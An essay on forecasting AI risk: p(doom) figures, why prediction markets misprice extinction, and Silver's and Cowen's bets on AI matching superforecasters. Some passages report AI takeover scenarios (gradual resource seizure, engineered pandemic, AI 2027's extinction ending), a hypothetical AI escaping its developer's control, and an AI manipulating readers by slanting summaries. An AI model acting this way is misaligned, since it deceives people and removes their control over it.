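In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, answers about the risk of extinction fell by a factor of about a million when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. People probably associate percentages with everyday events and odds with lotteries. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already thought about the subject. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous.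 Even a thousandfold drop would have turned the experts' 3% into about one in 33,000.

More discussion hasn't produced agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

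Some critics would stop using these probabilities altogether. The economist Tim Harford noted that p(doom) had suddenly gone mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put his own above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the term as a way to avoid thinking through a complicated question: "why not just make up a number". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the same complaint by arguing that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, listeners would ask for their evidence before acting.

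There is good reason to distrust any particular figure, because forecasters can't learn from past cases of civilizations building superhuman AI the way they learn from past elections. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and its budget will imply a rough estimate. The numbers are most useful for exposing disagreements, such as the one between 20% and 0.12%, that vaguer language would hide.

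### Why markets misprice distant events

Traders in prediction markets have to back their numbers with money, but long bets tie that money up, which is why few traders bother to correct the 7% chance that markets give Mamdani of winning a presidential nomination. In July 2024 Tyler Cowen told Silver on Conversations with Tyler that he had looked at markets on whether China would invade Taiwan and didn't take them seriously. Silver replied that the time horizons might be too long for anyone to act on.

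He compared them to a bet on next year's basketball champion, where the bookmaker might go bust or the bettor might die before the bet pays. A sports bettor's edge is often only 2 or 3%, less than the 8% return Silver assumed for stocks. The same edge is attractive on a game that ends tonight, because the bettor can use the money again tomorrow. Cowen was unconvinced by the basketball example because a season lasts less than a year, but the problem grows with every year of waiting.

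Suppose a contract pays out in five years if some disaster happens, and the true chance is 5%. A NO share then has a 95% chance of paying $1. If bonds pay 4% a year, a trader can turn 78 cents into about 95 cents by doing nothing clever at all, so the NO share is worth

0.95 / 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.78.

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe within five years is 5%, bonds yield 4% a year, and the winning side of a contract pays $1 at the end. A trader who knows this won't pay more than 0.95 / 1.04⁵, or about 78 cents, for NO, and so has no reason to push YES below 22 cents. The same trader won't pay more than 0.05 / 1.04⁵, or about 4 cents, for YES. When YES trades between 4 and 22 cents, the trader would rather buy bonds. If enthusiasts bid YES up to 20 cents, the price can stay there, and newspapers may report a 20% chance of disaster.

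Exchanges can narrow this range by paying interest. Kalshi began paying it on open positions in 2024. Polymarket has paid 4% a year on its market for the 2028 presidential election, according to *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post from a forecaster at Sentinel, a group that looks for early signs of global catastrophes. When the exchange pays as much as bonds do, a trader loses nothing by waiting, so the NO share in the example is worth its full 95 cents. But a trader who makes Silver's comparison with stocks, and expects 8% a year from them, still wouldn't pay 80 cents.

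### A contract nobody can collect

In a market on extinction, YES pays only when nobody is alive to collect, and interest can't fix that. One reader of the Sentinel post asked why anyone would put up real money on a position "they literally cannot win". The reader had seen people treat bets against extinction as free points, because if they were wrong they'd be dead. Silver mentioned the risk of dying before a payout when he was talking to Cowen about basketball.

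Traders can spend their winnings only if humanity survives, in which case NO pays $1. If bonds yield 4% a year, a NO share that pays in five years is therefore worth 1 / 1.04⁵, or about 82 cents, whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%. The risk doesn't affect this price because extinction would make the bonds worthless too. YES is worth nothing to anyone who cares only about money, but it can trade as high as 18 cents because NO buyers have to wait for their payout. If the exchange pays 4% interest to make up for the wait, NO becomes worth the full dollar and YES should fall to about zero, a price that would wrongly suggest traders are certain humanity is safe.

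People trade such contracts anyway on Manifold, an exchange that uses play money. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. The leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, with an engineered pandemic second. Another user created a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will settle the relevant markets correctly. A commenter pointed out that traders can't benefit when such markets resolve YES, so their prices work like a poll in which people with more play money get more votes. Such a poll may still be interesting, but it lacks the main advantage of markets over polls.

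A market on an AI disaster that leaves survivors would still understate the risk. Suppose there's an 8% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, including a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Traders can collect only if someone survives, so they should ignore the chance of extinction and price the contract near 3%, or three chances in 95. Silver's broader idea of doom, in which people live on without much control, at least leaves someone to pay. But it would be difficult to write resolution criteria for lost agency and to find a judge who still had enough agency to rule.

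### Indicators, conditions and interest rates

A more promising approach is to bet on earlier events that would change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe. These bets pay out while people are alive and can settle within a few years. The Sentinel post imagines 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. A donor could promise $100 million for defenses if an AI-enabled cyberattack ever caused more than $1 billion in damage, and release money sooner if a trusted forecast put the chance of such an attack above 5%. However, the post doubts that Polymarket is the most efficient way to spend $100 million on forecasting, and warns that the real threat may be one that nobody thought to ask about.

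Choosing good questions is itself a research problem. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be about extinction by 2100.

Suppose a woman thinks there's a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030. If it happens, her p(doom) will rise to 14%, and if it doesn't, her p(doom) will fall to 4%. Her current p(doom) should therefore be 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4%, or 5%. If a well-funded market later puts the chance of an escape at 50%, she should raise her p(doom) to 9%. She can trust the market's estimate of that chance more than her own, but the 14% and the 4% are still her own guesses, and no market can check them.

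Most of the disagreement is over those personal numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their two groups closer to agreement. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

Conditional forecasts try to estimate the links directly by asking how likely one event is if another happens. People who disagree about the overall risk might still agree that it would be lower under some policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, which makes it easy to ask thousands. He listed conditional questions as an open challenge. Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. Governments might agree to a moratorium on advanced AI only after a frightening accident, so forecasters could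 correctly expect more danger in worlds with a moratorium even if the moratorium itself made people safer. A conditional market on extinction has the same payout problem as an ordinary one.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have proposed looking at interest rates instead. Someone who expects the world to end can't profit afterward, but can borrow and spend beforehand. If many people did so, or just stopped saving for retirement, long-term interest rates would rise. The bond market is also far larger than any prediction market, and its traders don't need to agree on what counts as doom.

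In a simple economic model, a yearly risk of extinction raises the interest rate by about the same amount. A 10% risk spread over ten years would add roughly one percentage point, which investors might notice. But a 10% risk, the top of Silver's 2025 range, would add only about 0.14 points if spread evenly from now to 2100. Government borrowing or a change in expected growth could easily hide that. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to make everyone rich, since they would have less reason to save now. Low rates would be some evidence against an imminent catastrophe, while high rates could mean that investors expect either a disaster or a boom.

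## Silver's forecasts of AI progress, and how they have fared

Some of Silver's forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner than 2100, and the most specific one is about election forecasting. On Conversations with Tyler in July 2024, Tyler Cowen asked how long it would be before an AI could interview Silver for half an hour and then forecast the next presidential election better than he could. Silver didn't give a date. He said election forecasting was an oddly hard problem, with sparse data and a lot of judgment calls, so AI might take longer to master it than most work.

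Cowen then proposed an easier standard, an AI as good as one of Philip Tetlock's superforecasters. He guessed that this would take three to four years, "closer to three, maybe even two". Silver said he would take the over, meaning he'd bet on a longer wait. Cowen asked whether that meant five years or 200, and Silver answered "15 or 20".

Silver and Cowen returned to the question a year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). Cowen misremembered both forecasts, recalling Silver's as at least 10 to 15 years and his own as two to three. Silver said 10 to 15 years was "probably about right". Silver may have shortened his forecast by five years, or he may have forgotten it.

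| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 15 or 20 years (2039 or 2044) | 10 to 15 years "probably about right" (2035 to 2040) |
| Cowen | 2 to 4 years (2026 to 2028) | 1 to 2 years (2026 to 2027) |

### Why Silver expected a long wait

AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad shortly before the second conversation. Cowen had cited a forecast in 2024 that this would happen within a year, and he now offered the result as a reason to expect fast progress in forecasting too. Silver thought the two problems were very different, because an Olympiad problem stays the same while the inputs to an election or a market keep changing as people react to one another. He gave ChinaTalk the example of political fundraising emails. An AI can learn which wording brings in the most money, but once people have seen the same email 50 or 100 times, they stop responding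 to it or start to resent it.

Silver also suspected the AI labs of "teaching to the test", because an Olympiad medal brings prestige. Cowen replied that people ought to teach to the test if the test measures something important.

Silver also doubted whether an AI could pick up good judgment by studying people who have it. His partner is an artist with a very good eye, and Silver thought that learning his partner's tastes could raise his understanding of art to about a B+. That might be good enough for art, but a B+ trader often loses money to better traders.

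Cowen had a lower opinion of the skill involved. He said superforecasters are "not Einsteins", just disciplined people with good methods. He guessed that if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, the AI would already be as good as they were. He and Silver probably disagreed mainly about whether good methods, which can be written down for a machine to follow, are enough. Silver thought forecasting also took a great deal of general knowledge about how the world works, and in 2024 he had said that life experience probably helps.

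### The poker test

Silver's best evidence came from poker, a game he knows well. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (May 2025), he asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate a hand of Texas hold 'em among eight players with $5,000 each. The model made mistakes in almost every part of the hand. It had one player, a math professor, pay another $625 to stay in with an ace and a two, although three opponents had already shown strength. It lost track of the players' chips. At the end, a player with a pair of nines had the best hand, but the model split the pot between the two players she had beaten.

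He then tried Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that takes longer to answer, on eight more hands. It did better, but it still miscounted chips and described a flush draw that wasn't there.

However, when Silver asked o3 only which of two poker hands won, without the rest of the simulation, it answered correctly. He concluded that the models struggled when they had to do many things at once, and quoted a calculation by the writer Benjamin Todd. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. So a model can look hopeless at a long task and become useful after a fairly small improvement in its reliability at each step. Silver wrote that the models would "probably get there eventually" with poker.

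Computers already play excellent poker using programs called solvers, which calculate a strategy opponents can't exploit. Silver wanted to know whether a general language model could learn the game from text, and he wondered whether letting it use a solver would be cheating. The same question matters for his bet with Cowen, because the best AI forecasters are language models inside software built for forecasting.

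### General models and purpose-built systems

The test results available when the two men spoke in July 2025 favored Silver. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the leading models fell short of the best forecasters on the website Metaculus, though they might match an average user. Metaculus also runs tournaments in which bots answer the same questions as a team of professional forecasters, and in June 2025 it published results under the headline "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

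Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If an event happens after the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

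In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03 against the professionals. In the tournament that began in January 2026, Metaculus reported an average of −1.25 over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval for that average ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, these averages would mean that the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did in the first tournament and about 1% less in the second.

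The professionals still had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the tournament. Metaculus considers the team comparison more reliable because, with so many individuals, some will rank too high or too low by luck.

General models did much worse than the purpose-built bots. Metaculus gives dozens of them a summary of the news and the same short prompt, with instructions to imagine how the event might happen and how it might not, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. In early 2025 a simple bot of this kind won the tournament. In spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten, and only one, running on GPT-5.1, made the top 20. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and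 combines the forecasts from repeated runs.

That counts against Cowen's idea that a good prompt would be enough, although Metaculus's prompt is much shorter than the one he had in mind. It also gives little support to Silver's prediction that AI would take 15 or 20 years to match superforecasters, because adding search tools and a few rounds of checking is an obvious way for that to happen sooner.

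A second comparison puts the best AI systems level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, also runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasting. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. AI had caught up in May on questions generated from statistical series, such as economic data, where looking up many numbers helps. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions more often concern one-off events and are closer to the moving problems Silver had in mind.

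But the institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws on Metaculus's own analyses, is more cautious. It puts the bots level with active forecasters but below the best ones.

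### The trading profits

If AI can forecast that well, it should be able to make money. In his July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander described meeting a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell, and Alexander believed both founders.

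These profits are a poor measure of forecasting skill, even if the accounts are accurate. Founders who lose money have less reason to talk about it at conferences. Alexander also points out that software is faster and more diligent than people. A skilled human might spend hours finding one mispriced contract, bet a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, and then start again. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

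This is a problem for Silver's argument about the B+ trader. Such a trader loses to better ones, but software can look for contracts that good traders have ignored, where it only has to beat amateurs. The advantage may not last. When Alexander asked the Kalshi trader if he could make the same return again, the trader said no, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

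Results were closer when people and AIs competed directly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions, people took the top two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. Preseen also beat all the human entrants in a separate finance tournament, but one of its bots was in 40th place partway through the summer Cup. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly better at finance and people slightly better at everything else.

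He also estimated when the bots would match the top professionals. General models still scored well below the professionals on Metaculus's scale, but Metaculus had found that purpose-built software raised scores by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. With that gain added, the best systems would score about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top professionals. At the recent pace of 0.9 points a month, the gap would close in about six months, or around January 2027.

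### Cowen is well ahead

Cowen's forecast is far closer to what has happened. In 2024 he expected AI to match a superforecaster between 2026 and 2028, and by July 2026 the best systems had either done so or come very near. Silver's original forecast can now be right only if AI stays just short of that level until at least 2039. They were also discussing a single superforecaster, who is easier to match than the group median ForecastBench uses, because individual errors tend to cancel out in a median.

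The strongest remaining evidence for Silver's view is the performance of the nine professionals who beat every bot in the spring. Metaculus's users gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. But they gave a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a wait until the late 2030s. Silver doesn't seem to have commented on forecasts like these or on exchanges' contracts on AI milestones, though he told ChinaTalk that a team of professional Polymarket traders should include AI experts.

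Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled humans are already near the limit. Near-parity in 2026 is compatible with that view. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle whether AI will go far beyond the best people.

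AI forecasters matter even if they never improve, because they are cheap. Alexander used one to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It searched 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. However, nobody can score that forecast for years, and the tournaments mostly use questions that settle within months. Two AI systems also put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports the idea, decided that such questions were probably outside their expertise. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about people who wouldn't trust AI forecasters enough.

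### How much AI will change

Silver's broader forecast is harder to score. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he saw a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon (he didn't say how soon), and a 25% chance that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to a scenario in which AI is more important than the internet or the automobile but doesn't fundamentally change how people deal with one another.

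Even the mildest of those outcomes ranks high on the Technological Richter Scale, which Silver introduced in *On the Edge* to compare inventions by how much they disrupt society. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each whole number is a big step up. Credit cards and social media are 7s, while electricity, the automobile and the internet are 8s. The printing press and agriculture are 9s, and a 10 would begin a new epoch for the planet. The skeptical half of the forecast, in which AI is more important than the internet, would therefore make it at least a high 8.

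His doubts are mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In 2024 he thought progress might level off at the ability of a very smart human generalist. A year later he put progress at the 40th percentile of his expectations, which made it slightly disappointing. Silver (2025), in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*, wrote that his timelines had "slightly lengthened" and that the poker test had led him to discount an extremely fast takeoff. He expected AI's abilities to be "spiky", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

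By August 2026 he sounded more impressed. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) said he had spent about 700 hours since March building models with AI coding assistants, and that they made the work perhaps 30% faster. When he asked an OpenAI model to audit code that Claude had worked on, eight or nine of its ten suggestions were useful. He saw in it "the spark of figuring some stuff out on its own". He still hadn't seen breakthroughs that ordinary people would notice, such as new drugs. He knew AI was solving major problems in pure mathematics, but thought most people didn't care.

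He gave no new date in that conversation for when AI would match superforecasters. His account suggests he misjudged the order of events, since AI nearly caught up with the best forecasters before it produced the kind of breakthrough he was waiting for.

### The missing politics in *AI 2027*

Silver's most developed criticism of other people's forecasts concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AIs taking over AI research and quickly becoming far smarter than people. In one ending, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and in the other they stay under control and make the world rich. Silver had commented on a draft, as he disclosed in *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), an episode of Risky Business, his podcast with the writer Maria Konnikova.

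Silver admired the project and found its account of events up to 2026 convincing. His "big critique" was "where is the politics?" He said the scenario's president didn't resemble Donald Trump at all, although Trump would be in office for most of the period. He also thought the scenario underrated how a frightened public would respond to mass job losses. Governments might regulate AI badly, or a trade war might cut off supplies. Since any project moves only as fast as its slowest part, he expected politics to slow down even very capable AIs.

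His other objections were about speed. He argued that steep growth doesn't have to continue, citing Japan's economy, which seemed likely in the 1980s to overtake every other but then stalled. He said he would bet money against AI producing swarms of tiny robots or uploading human brains on the scenario's schedule, but would give such things more of a chance if the schedule were twice as long. Konnikova pointed out that the scenario has AIs designing technology that speeds up construction, but she agreed that people would still have to build that technology.

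They disagreed more sharply about persuasion. Silver doubted that AIs could talk people into handing over control, because people would know they were dealing with an AI and discount what it said, as a good poker player ignores a chatty opponent. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, said that the best ones never seem to be persuading anyone. An AI could do the same by slightly slanting a summary that someone had asked for. Her objection seems right for that case, since a reader who knows that a machine wrote the summary still doesn't know what was left out.

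Silver's political point has proved partly right. By August 2026, about 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their own communities, and the governors of New York and Texas had moved to slow construction. The authors had expected some of this. Their fictional version of OpenAI becomes very unpopular, and Silver thought they had made it more unpopular after his comments.

But the backlash hasn't clearly slowed AI. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviewed residents and politicians in Wisconsin and Michigan, told Silver that people in the industry saw the opposition as a minor roadblock. Moratoriums generally apply to new projects, while companies already have years of construction under way and can build in Canada or Australia. Silver was unsure what to conclude. He said that if AI replaces most human labor within a few years, politics can't carry on as normal. Either there will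 be upheaval on the scale of the American and French revolutions, or something is wrong with the prediction.
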